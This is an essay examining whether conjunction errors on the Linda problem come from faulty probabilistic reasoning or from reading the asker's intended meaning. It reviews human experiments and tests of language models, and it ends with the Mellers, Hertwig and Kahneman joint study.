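# Conjunction errors in language models: faulty reasoning or a reading of what the question means

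## The Linda problem and two ways to read a wrong answer

A conjunction is a statement that two things are both true, "A and B", and each of the two is a conjunct. By the laws of probability, a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its conjuncts. An answer that ranks it as more probable than one of them is a conjunction error. People often make this error on questions that look easy, and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about why. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. They sometimes make the error too, so the argument now extends to them.

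Most of the argument is about one question, the Linda problem. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave students a short description of a fictitious woman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. Five were filler, such as that she sells insurance. The other three were that Linda is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both.

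Most participants ranked "both" above "bank teller", and training in statistics made almost no difference. The rate was 89% among undergraduates with no background in the subject, 90% among graduate and medical students who had taken at least one course, and 85% among doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses. Tversky and Kahneman then cut the list to those two statements and showed them to 142 undergraduates, half of whom saw them in reverse order. In this group, 85% chose the conjunction. When the researchers left out the sketch and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly, so the sketch contributed to the error. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and a feminist bank teller resembles Linda more than a bank teller does.

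### The conjunction rule

The law that these answers break is the conjunction rule, and its proof takes two lines. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability that Linda is a bank teller is therefore the probability that she is a feminist one plus the probability that she is a non-feminist one, and the second of these cannot be less than zero:

P(teller) = P(teller and feminist) + P(teller and not feminist) ≥ P(teller and feminist)

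The proof uses no facts about Linda, and it holds whether feminism and bank work go together, exclude each other or are unrelated.

Suppose that a woman who fits the sketch has a 0.05 probability of being a bank teller, and that, if she is a bank teller, she has a 0.8 probability of being a feminist. The probability that she is both is then 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Out of 1,000 such women, 50 would be bank tellers, of whom 40 would be feminists and 10 would not. A more suggestive sketch could raise the 0.8 towards 1, but the probability of the conjunction still couldn't exceed 0.05, the probability that she is a bank teller.

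Given the same numbers, a careful person might still pick the conjunction. Anyone who took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist would be comparing 0.04 with 0.01, and would correctly judge the longer statement four times as likely. Experiments are needed to test whether people do read the shorter statement that way, but it is possible because listeners routinely infer more than the words state.

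### What speakers convey without stating it

The standard account of how they do so comes from the philosopher Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice observed that conversation is normally a joint effort, in which each party expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He called this expectation the cooperative principle. It includes more specific maxims, which say that speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

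In one of his examples, a motorist standing beside a stationary car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The motorist infers that she thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell. She hasn't said so, but he assumes that she is trying to help, and her reply would be irrelevant if she thought the garage was shut. Grice called what the motorist infers a conversational implicature, meaning something a speaker conveys without stating it, which the listener works out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative.

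Two properties of implicatures matter for the Linda problem. First, a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words ("but it closes at six") without taking back anything she stated. Second, an implicature can be false while the statement is true. If the passer-by knew that the garage was shut, she misled the motorist but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, did not lie to him. What someone conveys can differ from what she literally says, in questions as well as statements.

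The Linda problem can be read as a conversation. The tester describes a woman's character and politics, then asks whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Taken literally, the question makes the description irrelevant, because "bank teller" is the right answer however she is described. A listener who assumes that the tester is being cooperative will expect the description to bear on the answer, and may look for a question on which it does. They could take the tester to be asking which statement fits Linda better, which is more informative about her, or whether she is a feminist bank teller or another kind. The conjunction is a good answer to all of these.

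### Two readings of the error

The same wrong answer can be explained in two ways. On the **reasoning-flaw reading**, the respondent understood the question as the tester meant it but misjudged the probabilities. Only this kind of error should be called a conjunction fallacy. On the **intent reading**, the respondent answered a different question, which they reasonably thought the asker meant. Taken literally, the answer still breaks the conjunction rule, but it doesn't come from a poor grasp of probability.

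Tversky and Kahneman saw this difficulty and proposed a way to tell faulty reasoning from misunderstanding. They called an error a fallacy when most people who make it would agree, after an explanation, that the mistake was conceptual and not just verbal, that they would probably have made it again on similar problems, and that they should have known better. People who only misunderstood the question will protest that they knew the right answer all along. Some of the evidence seems to meet this standard for a fallacy. When the researchers confronted 24 physicians with similar errors about patients' symptoms, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended the answers. Other evidence is harder to interpret. One participant in the Linda studies accepted the conjunction rule and then added, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Tversky and Kahneman counted this among the replies of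 people who did not try to defend themselves, but the participant could just as well have been answering a different question. The test is even weaker for a language model, which may agree with a correction simply because the user has made one.

A better test is to reword the question so that only its literal meaning is left. If the intent reading is right, the error should largely disappear, because respondents will now answer the question the tester had in mind. The error should persist if the reasoning-flaw reading is right, since rewording doesn't correct the faulty judgement. In people, the result falls in between. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of more than three decades of experiments, reports that misunderstanding somewhat inflated the original error rates, but that no rewording has eliminated the effect. With a suitable scenario, the error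 can still occur in more than half of judgements even when the question is carefully phrased.

Neither outcome settles the matter by itself. Rewording the question can improve people's reasoning as well as their understanding of it. Tversky and Kahneman suspected this of a version in which participants chose which statement to bet on, since a bet draws attention to the case where one option pays and the other does not. A sentence that seems clear to the tester may also still seem odd to respondents and lead them to look for a hidden point. Nor does the same explanation have to apply to everyone. A group in which 85% make the error could easily include both people who reason incorrectly and people who interpret the question differently.

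### What it means for a language model to read intent

Here, a model "reads intent" to the extent that its answer shifts with cues to what the asker wants while the facts of the case stay the same. Suppose one prompt introduces the Linda question as an item from a probability exam, and another introduces it as a request for help with a character in a novel. A model that picks "bank teller" after the first and the conjunction after the second is reading intent in this sense. The definition covers only behaviour, so the intent reading does not require the model to have inner experience or a view of what the asker wants.

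It does exclude some kinds of sensitivity. The answer has to shift in the direction the cue suggests, and the cue has to carry information about the asker's purpose. The order of the two options usually carries no such information, so a model that changes its answer when they are swapped is not responding to what the asker wants.

A model might pick up this habit from its training text, which is full of questions whose askers meant more than they wrote, followed by replies from people who understood them. Training a model to predict those replies should teach it something about how what people write relates to what they mean. But the same text is also full of human misjudgements of probability, which a model could learn to reproduce. The fact that models learn from people therefore makes both readings plausible, but doesn't show which is correct.

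### Two causes that fit neither reading

With models, two other things can produce a conjunction error, or hide one.

The first is recall of a known puzzle. The Linda problem and its solution appear in textbooks, encyclopedias and many articles, so a model may give the right answer because it usually follows the question in print, whether or not the model grasps the rule. Recall can also cause errors when someone alters the puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives a reply by OpenAI's model o1 to a changed Linda question as an example of interference from the familiar version.

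The other cause is random variation. Models usually choose their words partly by chance, and their answers also change when someone rephrases the question. Suppose a model's estimates centre on the correct values from above, 0.05 for "bank teller" and 0.04 for the conjunction, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model will then rate the conjunction as more probable in about 24% of attempts. These errors occur because the noise is large relative to the gap of 0.01, not because the model has a mistaken belief about Linda or has misread the question. But noise that is equally likely to widen or narrow the gap can't raise the error rate above one half, so it can't by itself explain a model that errs nearly every time. Rewording the question provides a further check. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether models' probabilities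 obey a different law of probability, and asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate persistent violations from those that depend on the phrasing.

### The first tests on language models

Binz and Schulz ran an early test of the Linda problem on a language model in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022; journal version 2023). They gave the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a dozen classic puzzles from psychology, including this one. To tell a human-like mistake from an arbitrary one, they added a third option, that Linda is a member of the NRA (the American gun-owners' association). This option is neither correct nor one people would plausibly choose. GPT-3 chose the conjunction. Across all twelve puzzles, it gave six correct answers and made six mistakes, all of them ones people commonly make.

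This is thin evidence for either reading. It consists of one answer to one prompt, from a model set to respond the same way every time. It includes no variant of the Linda question that might have separated a misjudgement from a misreading. Binz and Schulz themselves cautioned that GPT-3's training text probably included these puzzles or similar ones, and they found that small changes to the puzzles could produce mistakes no person would make. For example, when the prompt said that 85% of a city's cabs were green and 15% blue, GPT-3 put the probability that the cab in an accident was black at 20%.

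Later models did better on similar questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several generations of models ten questions about beliefs, drawn from research on human bias. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got all ten. Some recent models make few or no errors on direct tests of the conjunction rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made none in *OptimismBench* (2026). Familiar wording may still make a model look better than it is. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. It answered a classic conjunction question correctly all 500 times and an edited version wrongly all 500 times.

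## Does "bank teller" get read as "bank teller and not a feminist"?

From 1984 onwards, Adler and other critics of the Linda experiments suggested that many participants take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist. Tentori and Crupi (2011) point out in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* that Tversky and Kahneman had already discussed this possibility. Politzer, in *Reasoning, Judgment, and Pragmatics*, distinguishes an inclusive reading of "Linda is a bank teller" (a bank teller, feminist or not) from an exclusive one (a bank teller but not a feminist).

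The argument for the exclusive reading starts from the observation that people rarely offer a choice between a thing and a narrower version of it. When a waiter asks, "Coffee, or coffee with milk?", the guest takes "coffee" to mean black coffee, because otherwise it would include coffee with milk and there would be nothing to choose between. In the Linda question, a feminist bank teller likewise fits both options if they are taken literally, so a listener who expects a real choice looks for another reading. Because the longer option mentions feminism, its omission from the shorter one seems deliberate, and the listener concludes that the shorter option describes a bank teller who isn't a feminist.

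People make a similar inference when they read "some" as "some but not all". Someone who knew that all the squares on a blackboard were white would normally say "all", so saying "some" suggests that the others aren't white. Politzer borrows the linguist Ducrot's idea that people tend "to comprehend a limited assertion as the assertion of a limitation". How often they do so depends on what they think the speaker knows. In one of Politzer's experiments, participants read a radar operator's statement that some spots on the screen were large. About 75% took this to mean "not all" when they believed that the operator was certain, but only about 50% did when they believed that she was rushed and unsure.

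The Linda problem offers "bank teller" as an option in a question and nobody asserts it, so it takes separate evidence to show that people read options the way they read assertions. Some of that evidence comes from children. In a task that Piaget devised, an adult shows a child a picture of five daisies and three tulips and asks whether there are more daisies or more flowers. Children are about eight or nine before half of them answer correctly. Politzer argues that younger children compare the daisies with the tulips, and reports an experiment that supports this. When 6- and 7-year-olds were asked to point to the flowers and then to the daisies, 90% pointed to all the flowers. When other children were asked to point to the daisies first, half of them then pointed only to the tulips as "the flowers".

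In a further experiment, children aged 5 to 8 first did a pointing task, then heard a question that named all three classes (tulips, daisies and flowers). Half of the 5-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 6% in a control group. The 7- and 8-year-olds were nearly perfect, compared with 30% in the control group. The pointing is stronger evidence than the answers because it shows how a child understood the word, whether or not the child could compare the numbers.

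### When the exclusive reading favours the conjunction

In the earlier example, where Linda has a 0.05 probability of being a bank teller, the exclusive reading makes the conjunction the better choice by 0.04 to 0.01. Writing T for "bank teller" and F for "feminist", the general case is:

P(T and F) = P(T) × P(F given T)

P(T and not F) = P(T) × (1 − P(F given T))

P(T) appears in both lines, so how unlikely Linda is to work in a bank has no effect on which is larger. The conjunction is larger exactly when P(F given T) is above one half, meaning the added event is more likely than not, given the first. *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies* (Lu, 2015) states this condition for the special case in which the two events are independent and the added event has a probability above 0.5. The general result doesn't require independence, but without it a respondent has to consider whether bank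 tellers are more or less likely than other women to be feminists.

The exclusive reading can change a listener's answer even if the listener isn't sure of it. In *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, Dulany and Hilton (1991) describe working out what a speaker means as itself a judgement under uncertainty. Suppose a respondent gives the exclusive reading a probability of *e* and wants to pick the statement most likely to be true in the sense the tester meant. With the Linda figures, the short option has a probability of 0.05 × (1 − *e*) + 0.01 × *e*, or 0.05 − 0.04*e*. This drops below the conjunction's 0.04 once *e* passes 0.25, so someone who thinks the tester probably meant the words literally could still sensibly choose the conjunction.

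The condition also shows why Linda is a poor case for separating the two explanations. A trait that fits the sketch is usually one she probably has, so judging by resemblance and reading the short option exclusively lead to the same choice. The two explanations predict different choices when the added event fits the sketch but is still unlikely. Suppose the longer option said that Linda is a bank teller who was once arrested at a demonstration. If she has a 0.05 probability of being a bank teller, and a bank teller who fits the sketch has a 0.2 probability of such an arrest, the conjunction has a probability of 0.01, against 0.04 for a bank teller with no arrest. The short option would then be correct on either reading, so the exclusive reading could not justify choosing the conjunction.

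### Tests on people

Dulany and Hilton ran four experiments, based on four of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, to find out how participants understood the short option. They either asked participants for their interpretation or added information that steered them towards one. They counted an answer as a fallacy only if the participant had taken the short option literally. By this standard, they put the fallacy rate between 0% and 38%, compared with the 85% and 90% that Tversky and Kahneman had reported. Non-literal interpretations were most common where participants were most likely to favour the conjunction.

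The estimate depends on people's reports of their own interpretations, and people may report a meaning that makes their answer look sensible. The reports also don't quite match the exclusive reading. In the second experiment, people most often took "bank teller" to mean that the evidence was insufficient to say more about Linda, which is different from saying that she isn't a feminist. The comparison of 0.04 with 0.01 doesn't apply to that interpretation.

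Politzer describes an experiment in which he and Noveck changed the wording instead. Participants read about Daniel, a very brilliant and determined student. One group judged three options: that Daniel entered medical school, that he dropped out for lack of interest, and that he graduated. Graduating requires entering, so these options are nested even though none contains the word "and". Another group saw the nesting spelled out, as in "Daniel entered Medical School and graduated". Politzer and Noveck expected more errors in this version because readers would be more likely to take plain "entered" as "entered and did no more". The error rate was 31% without "and", 53% with it, and 77% on a problem of the Linda type.

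Ignorance of the conjunction rule is a poor explanation for the rise in errors from 31% to 53%, since both versions had the same logic and the version with more errors made that logic more obvious. But about three in ten participants erred even with the wording designed to avoid the exclusive reading.

Other researchers have tried to block that reading. The simplest way is to state the inclusive meaning in the short option, describing Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". When Tversky and Kahneman used this wording, fewer participants made the error, but 57% still did. However, the phrase can also suggest that Linda would work in a bank regardless of her politics, which is a stronger claim than that she works in one.

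Researchers can avoid the awkward phrase by adding a third option, so that participants choose between "bank teller", "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller and not a feminist". If the plain option also meant "not a feminist", the list would contain the same option twice, and a cooperative tester wouldn't write such a list. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) used this technique in *The conjunction fallacy*, and Wedell and Moro (2008) used it for every problem in two experiments in *Testing boundary conditions for the conjunction fallacy*. Wedell and Moro tested the same participants under different conditions, comparing choices with numerical estimates, questions about probability with questions about frequency, and pairs of likely events with pairs in which only one was likely.

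*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reports that the third option brought the error rate below that of the original experiments, but that the error remained prevalent. It concludes that misreading the short option can't be the primary cause. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson also observed frequent violations when people placed bets, in a design that discouraged the exclusive reading. The size of the drop is less certain than the persistence of the error, because the lower rates and the original ones come from different studies. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure how many people had been reading "bank teller" exclusively.

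Defenders of the intent reading can reply that a third option removes only one misunderstanding. Many of Dulany and Hilton's participants took plain "bank teller" to mean that the evidence supports saying no more, and a reader can still take it that way when all three options are listed. The longer list may even encourage this, because the plain option now covers exactly the same cases as the other two together, and a reader may still wonder why it is there. The third option also doesn't address Politzer's objection that participants who expect the sketch to matter may treat the task as a test of their psychological insight. But that objection applies whatever "bank teller" means, so it would explain the participants' answers without the exclusive reading.

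Experiments in which each person judges only one statement raise the same difficulty. One group rates "bank teller" and another rates the conjunction, so nobody has a reason to think that the tester left feminism out on purpose. The conjunction still gets the higher ratings. Politzer again attributes this to the participants' wish to make the sketch relevant.

### Whether language models draw the inference

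If a model always takes words literally, the exclusive reading can't explain its conjunction errors. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models and 313 people on a similar inference, from "if" to "only if". Someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" will normally conclude that they won't get the money unless they mow, although the sentence doesn't rule out other ways to earn it. As in the exclusive reading of "bank teller", the listener assumes that what the speaker didn't mention is ruled out.

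In people, this step can look like bad logic. Politzer describes an experiment in which participants learned that if there was a dog in a box, there was also an orange. They drew conclusions that don't follow 70% of the time, inferring that there was no orange when told there was no dog, or that there was a dog when told there was an orange. The rate fell to 30% in another group that also learned that if there was a tiger in the box, there was an orange.

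Morosi and colleagues used prompts with a similar structure. In one, the lawn is still unmown, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed it, and the question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money. More than 88% of people's answers to such items were "no", which treats "if" as "only if". Other items had sentences such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not John is hungry, and 57% of people's answers reflected that. Twelve models, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept closely to the literal logic of "if". Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, treated "if" as "only if" everywhere, even in the pizza items. Morosi and colleagues interpreted the behavior of these eight as a fixed rule, and concluded that models are good at literal meaning but poor at adjusting it to the context.

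On this evidence, some models might read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist" while others don't, but the scoring makes this uncertain. Taken strictly literally, the question about Paul can't be answered, since he might have earned the money some other way. The researchers sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but sorted models' answers only into true and false. The question also resembles a logic exercise, so a model that answers it literally may have correctly judged what kind of answer is expected. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

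In another experiment, Dentella and colleagues (2024) reported that models understood simple English statements less well than people did. But when Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) reanalysed it in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, they noticed that 40% of the test questions were about actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. For example, after reading that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, respondents had to say whether, "in this context", Mary was kissed. Only "no" counted as correct, so Mixtral, an open-weight model, lost credit for answering "yes" and explaining that Mary had taken part in the kissing.

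Goldberg and colleagues put the same questions to 120 people. Those who could reread the statement while answering got 85% right, while those who couldn't got 73%, compared with 81% for GPT-4. People made more errors on the actions that are usually mutual, and so did Bard and Gemini, the weakest models in the comparison. OpenAI's o1 made no errors. The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), concludes that people and weaker models are both sensitive to what statements suggest beyond their literal meaning.

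That sensitivity may have nothing to do with the speaker. People often return a kiss, so a model could guess that someone kissed Mary without considering why the writer chose those words. Such a guess is closer to Tversky and Kahneman's judgement by resemblance than to an implicature. Goldberg and colleagues provide better evidence of adjustment to the asker in a smaller test, in which GPT-4o rated how grammatical seven odd sentences were. When it received the same instructions as ordinary participants, its ratings mostly resembled theirs. When the prompt asked for the ratings that professional linguists would give, five of the seven matched the expert answers. But that prompt stated whose standard to use, so GPT-4o didn't have to infer it.

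The exclusive reading is like taking "some" to mean "some but not all". In both, a speaker who says less seems to deny the rest. Models do well on this kind of inference in Kang (2026), *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, which gave 36 short items to 20 people and two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-flash-1.5. In one item, a student says of their homework, "I've done some of it", and the respondent picks one of two interpretations. People chose the intended meaning 92% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 86% and Gemini 81%. Neither model made a mistake on "some" or on numbers, where "five courses" means exactly five. Both models did worse when a speaker hinted at something with a roundabout phrase, such as saying that Carolyn "had the ability to paint the board" to suggest that she didn't paint it.

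Kang explained in the prompt what an implicature is and asked which meaning the speaker intended, so the results show that these models can draw the inference when told to look for one. Morosi and colleagues gave no such hint, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, found that models reliably generate other things a speaker could have said or meant, but are weaker at assessing those alternatives by formal criteria. The Linda problem supplies the alternative, so a model only has to recognize what the contrast implies. However, Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, warn against scoring models by one "correct" interpretation, since people vary in what they infer. A model that reads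 "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist" only some of the time could still resemble a population of human readers.

The experiments by Morosi and colleagues, Goldberg and colleagues, and Kang did not ask models to compare a statement about someone like Linda with a narrower version of it, so they leave open whether a model that chooses the conjunction has read the short option exclusively, as "bank teller and not a feminist". The rewordings tried on people would work just as well on models. If the exclusive reading is the cause, the model should switch to "bank teller" when the prompt adds "whether or not she is a feminist", and also when "bank teller and not a feminist" is added to the options. A switch would be weaker evidence than it seems, because clarifying the question also reveals its logic. If a model kept choosing the conjunction under both rewordings, the exclusive reading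 would be much harder to accept as the explanation.

### Answer formats that impose the exclusive reading

Even a model that takes "bank teller" literally may appear not to if it has to answer with a probability distribution. A distribution divides a total of 1 between the listed options, assuming that exactly one of them is true. This suits a question such as which of three candidates will win an election. But both Linda options are true if she is a feminist bank teller, and neither is true if she isn't a bank teller. Their literal probabilities, 0.05 and 0.04, add up to 0.09, not 1.

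A respondent who knows all the right probabilities therefore still has to decide what the two numbers should mean. At least three answers are defensible:

| What the respondent takes the numbers to mean | "Bank teller" | "Bank teller and feminist" |
|---|---|---|
| The literal probabilities, scaled up to total 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Which kind of bank teller Linda is, if she is one | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Which option correctly answers "Which is more probable?" | 1.00 | 0.00 |

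The middle row is the exclusive reading. Of every 50 bank tellers who fit the sketch, 40 are feminists. These 40 fit both options, but the distribution can count each woman only once. A respondent who counts them under the option that describes them more fully will give the conjunction 40 out of 50, or 0.80. If the tester reads the output as two literal probabilities, this looks like a conjunction error, although the respondent has made no mistake about Linda. Jev's output has this format, so it has the same ambiguity.

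A tester can avoid the problem by asking for each probability on its own scale from 0 to 1, without requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. The tester can also replace the options with mutually exclusive ones: a feminist bank teller, a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and someone who isn't a bank teller. Their probabilities are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95, which do add up to 1, and the tester can add 0.04 and 0.01 to get the probability that Linda is a bank teller. But the tester can't detect conjunction errors this way, because that sum can never be smaller than the probability that she is a feminist bank teller.

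## What "probable" and "and" are taken to mean

Asking for each probability on its own scale helps only if the respondent and the tester mean the same thing by "probability". The everyday word is looser, and people call a story improbable when they don't believe it, without calculating anything. A respondent who thinks the Linda question is about which description is easier to believe can choose the conjunction without misjudging any mathematical probability.

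In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue that many respondents take "probable" in a nonmathematical sense, because the mathematical one would make the sketch of Linda irrelevant. Reference works list "plausible", "credible" and "conceivable" among the word's meanings, so listeners have to choose one from the context.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich to see which meaning people choose, and 15 made the conjunction error. The students then had to explain the task to an imaginary person with limited German who didn't know the word "probability". Hertwig and Gigerenzer counted only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases as mathematical. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", with nine mentions. Twelve of the 15 students who had made the error gave no mathematical paraphrase. But people who have to avoid a word use a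 simpler one, so a student who said "how possible it is" may still have meant how likely it is.

Their second experiment relies less on what people say they meant. Before ranking the statements by probability, some students in Salzburg rated how typical Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reasoned that this rating gave the description of Linda a purpose. They also reasoned that students wouldn't expect to be asked the same thing twice, so they would be freer to read "probable" mathematically. The error rate fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud.

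The transcripts make this result less impressive. Of the students who thought aloud after the typicality question, 16 ranked the conjunction last. Five of them mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, but seven thought a bank teller couldn't be a feminist, so they reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

If people already take "probable" to mean "believable", swapping the words should change little. Hertwig and Gigerenzer checked this with data from Macdonald and Gilhooly (1990), who had one group rank eight statements by probability and another rank them by believability. "Bank teller" had an average rank of 5.9 for probability and 5.7 for believability, and the conjunction had average ranks of 4.6 and 4.8. The intent reading predicts this match, but so does the reasoning-flaw reading, since people who judge probability by resemblance would produce much the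 same ranking whichever word they saw.

### Asking "how many"

A tester can avoid the word "probable" by asking how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and feminists. The question is then about a group instead of one woman, and it asks for a count, which respondents can hardly mistake for a rating of plausibility. They also give a number for each statement instead of ranking the statements, and they can more easily notice that the second group is part of the first.

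Tversky and Kahneman found that asking for a count reduced errors from 58% to 25% on a question about heart attacks. They thought that mentioning a number of people helped respondents see that one group contained the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that the change of wording mattered more, and tried to separate the two effects. When they described 200 women like Linda and asked how many fitted each statement, 13% of respondents made the error. When they described Linda alone and left out the number of women, 16% did. When they kept the 200 women but said that Linda was one of them, picked at random, and asked for the *probability* of each statement, the rate was 67%.

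They concluded that the word makes the difference, but the last version is also evidence against that conclusion. If someone picks Linda at random from 200 women, the probability that she is a bank teller is the share of bank tellers among the 200. There seems to be no other sensible way to read "probability" there, yet two-thirds of respondents still made the error.

Rankings raise a further problem for their account. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, describe an earlier study in which Hertwig asked people to rank groups of women by frequency instead of estimating their size. The task did not use the word "probability", but 21 of 25 people (84%) still made the error. Sloman and colleagues (2003) found errors in 69.9% of people who ranked frequencies and 33.3% of those who estimated them. One reason may be that people who rank have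 to choose between statements that seem equally likely to them, while people who estimate can give both the same number.

Whether people rank or estimate also affects a result that looks very damaging to the intent reading. Tentori and colleagues asked which group would be most numerous among 100 Scandinavians: people with blond hair, with blond hair and blue eyes, or with blond hair but not blue eyes. According to Hertwig and colleagues, 46% chose blond hair and blue eyes. When they instead asked 76 people to estimate the size of each group, only 17% made the conjunction error. The meaning of "probable" can't explain that gap, since neither version used the word.

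### Betting on the answer

Asking people to bet on a statement avoids the word "probable". To have the best chance of winning, they should choose the statement most likely to be true, even if another sounds more believable. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which statement about Linda they would bet on for a chance to win $10, the error rate was 56%, compared with 89% in the standard version.

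They also tried bets on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Players would win $25 if their chosen sequence of colours came up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does, but 65% of one group and 62% of another preferred it. Macdonald (1986) objected that players may have thought only the number of each colour mattered. On that interpretation the longer sequence is the better bet, because the probability of getting two greens and four reds in six rolls is 0.082, while the probability of getting one green and four reds in five rolls is 0.041.

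Later researchers used real money and events that had not yet happened. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) compared bets with ordinary probability questions. In one item, the shorter option was that teenage smoking in Texas would fall by at least 15% by a certain date, and the longer option added that the state's cigarette tax would rise by $1 a pack. People made conjunction errors as often when choosing which statement to bet on as when judging which was more probable. A Rice University thesis, *The conjunction fallacy under probability and betting instructions*, also found no significant difference in either of two experiments. Sides was at Rice too, so the two works may overlap.

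These results show that people make the error without the word "probable", but not that the word has no effect on the error rate in the Linda problem. The Texas item has no character sketch, so people had less reason to look for an unusual meaning of "probable", and there was less to correct by replacing the word. With Linda, the bet lowered the error rate by 33 percentage points.

Bonini and colleagues had people divide money between three bets: that one event would happen, that it would happen together with a second, and that it would happen without the second. In two of five tasks, the average stake on both events happening was significantly larger than the average stake on the single event. A stricter standard counted any money on either conjunction as an error, because the single event wins whenever the conjunction does and sometimes when it doesn't. By this standard, 76% of responses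 were errors. However, people who spread their money over every option out of caution would also fail, even if they had put most of it on the single event.

More recently, *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy* reported that Democrats often valued a bet on both a Harris victory and economic improvement more than a bet on either alone. The tendency was much weaker when the bet paired her victory with economic decline. A loose sense of "probable" can't explain this difference, because people were valuing bets in both cases. But Democrats may have expected a Harris victory to improve the economy, which raises the question of how people understand "and".

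### Other senses of "and"

The conjunction rule applies only if "A and B" means that both are true. Hertwig and colleagues point out that people also use "and" in other ways. In the union sense, it adds one group to another, so "We have invited friends and colleagues to the party" includes friends who aren't colleagues. In the temporal sense, it means "and then", as in "I went to the store and bought some whisky." In the conditional sense, it links a result to a condition, so "Smile and the world smiles with you" means that the world will smile if you do. Someone who read the longer Linda option this way would be judging how likely she is to be a feminist if she is a bank teller. With the earlier figures, that probability is 0.8, while the probability that she is both is 0.04.

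The union sense can't explain the original Linda result, as Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge. "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" clearly makes both claims about one woman. But the union sense could matter in the versions that ask for counts. In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky had one group estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda were "bank tellers", and another how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group gave higher estimates. When Hertwig repeated this in Munich, the averages were 132 and 337, but a third group estimated only 125 "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". He concluded that some people had added the bank tellers and the feminists together.

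### The opponents' joint study

Kahneman accepted that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that this had misled his participants. He and Hertwig agreed to test this together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) report three experiments in which each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one description. They tested whether the groups who saw a conjunction gave higher estimates than the group who saw only "bank tellers".

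The two men recorded different predictions for "bank tellers and are feminists", a phrase that makes the union sense unlikely. Hertwig expected the effect to disappear, and Kahneman expected it to remain. Kahneman also expected it with "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and". Both expected no effect with "bank tellers who are feminists". After the first experiment, each could propose one more. Hertwig's removed the filler item, an unrelated group whose size participants also had to estimate. Kahneman's used five fillers and had participants rank all the groups before estimating their sizes.

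| Average estimate out of 100 | First experiment (one filler) | Second (no filler) | Third (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank tellers" | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| "Bank tellers who are feminists" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| "Feminist bank tellers" | 32.3 | not tested | not tested |

In the first experiment, all four conjunctions in the table received significantly higher estimates than "bank tellers". This contradicted Hertwig's prediction for "and are" and both men's predictions for "who are". Without the filler, only plain "and" received higher estimates, as Hertwig's account predicts. With five fillers, "and are" did so again. A second sketch in the first experiment, of a man called James, showed no effect with any of the phrases.

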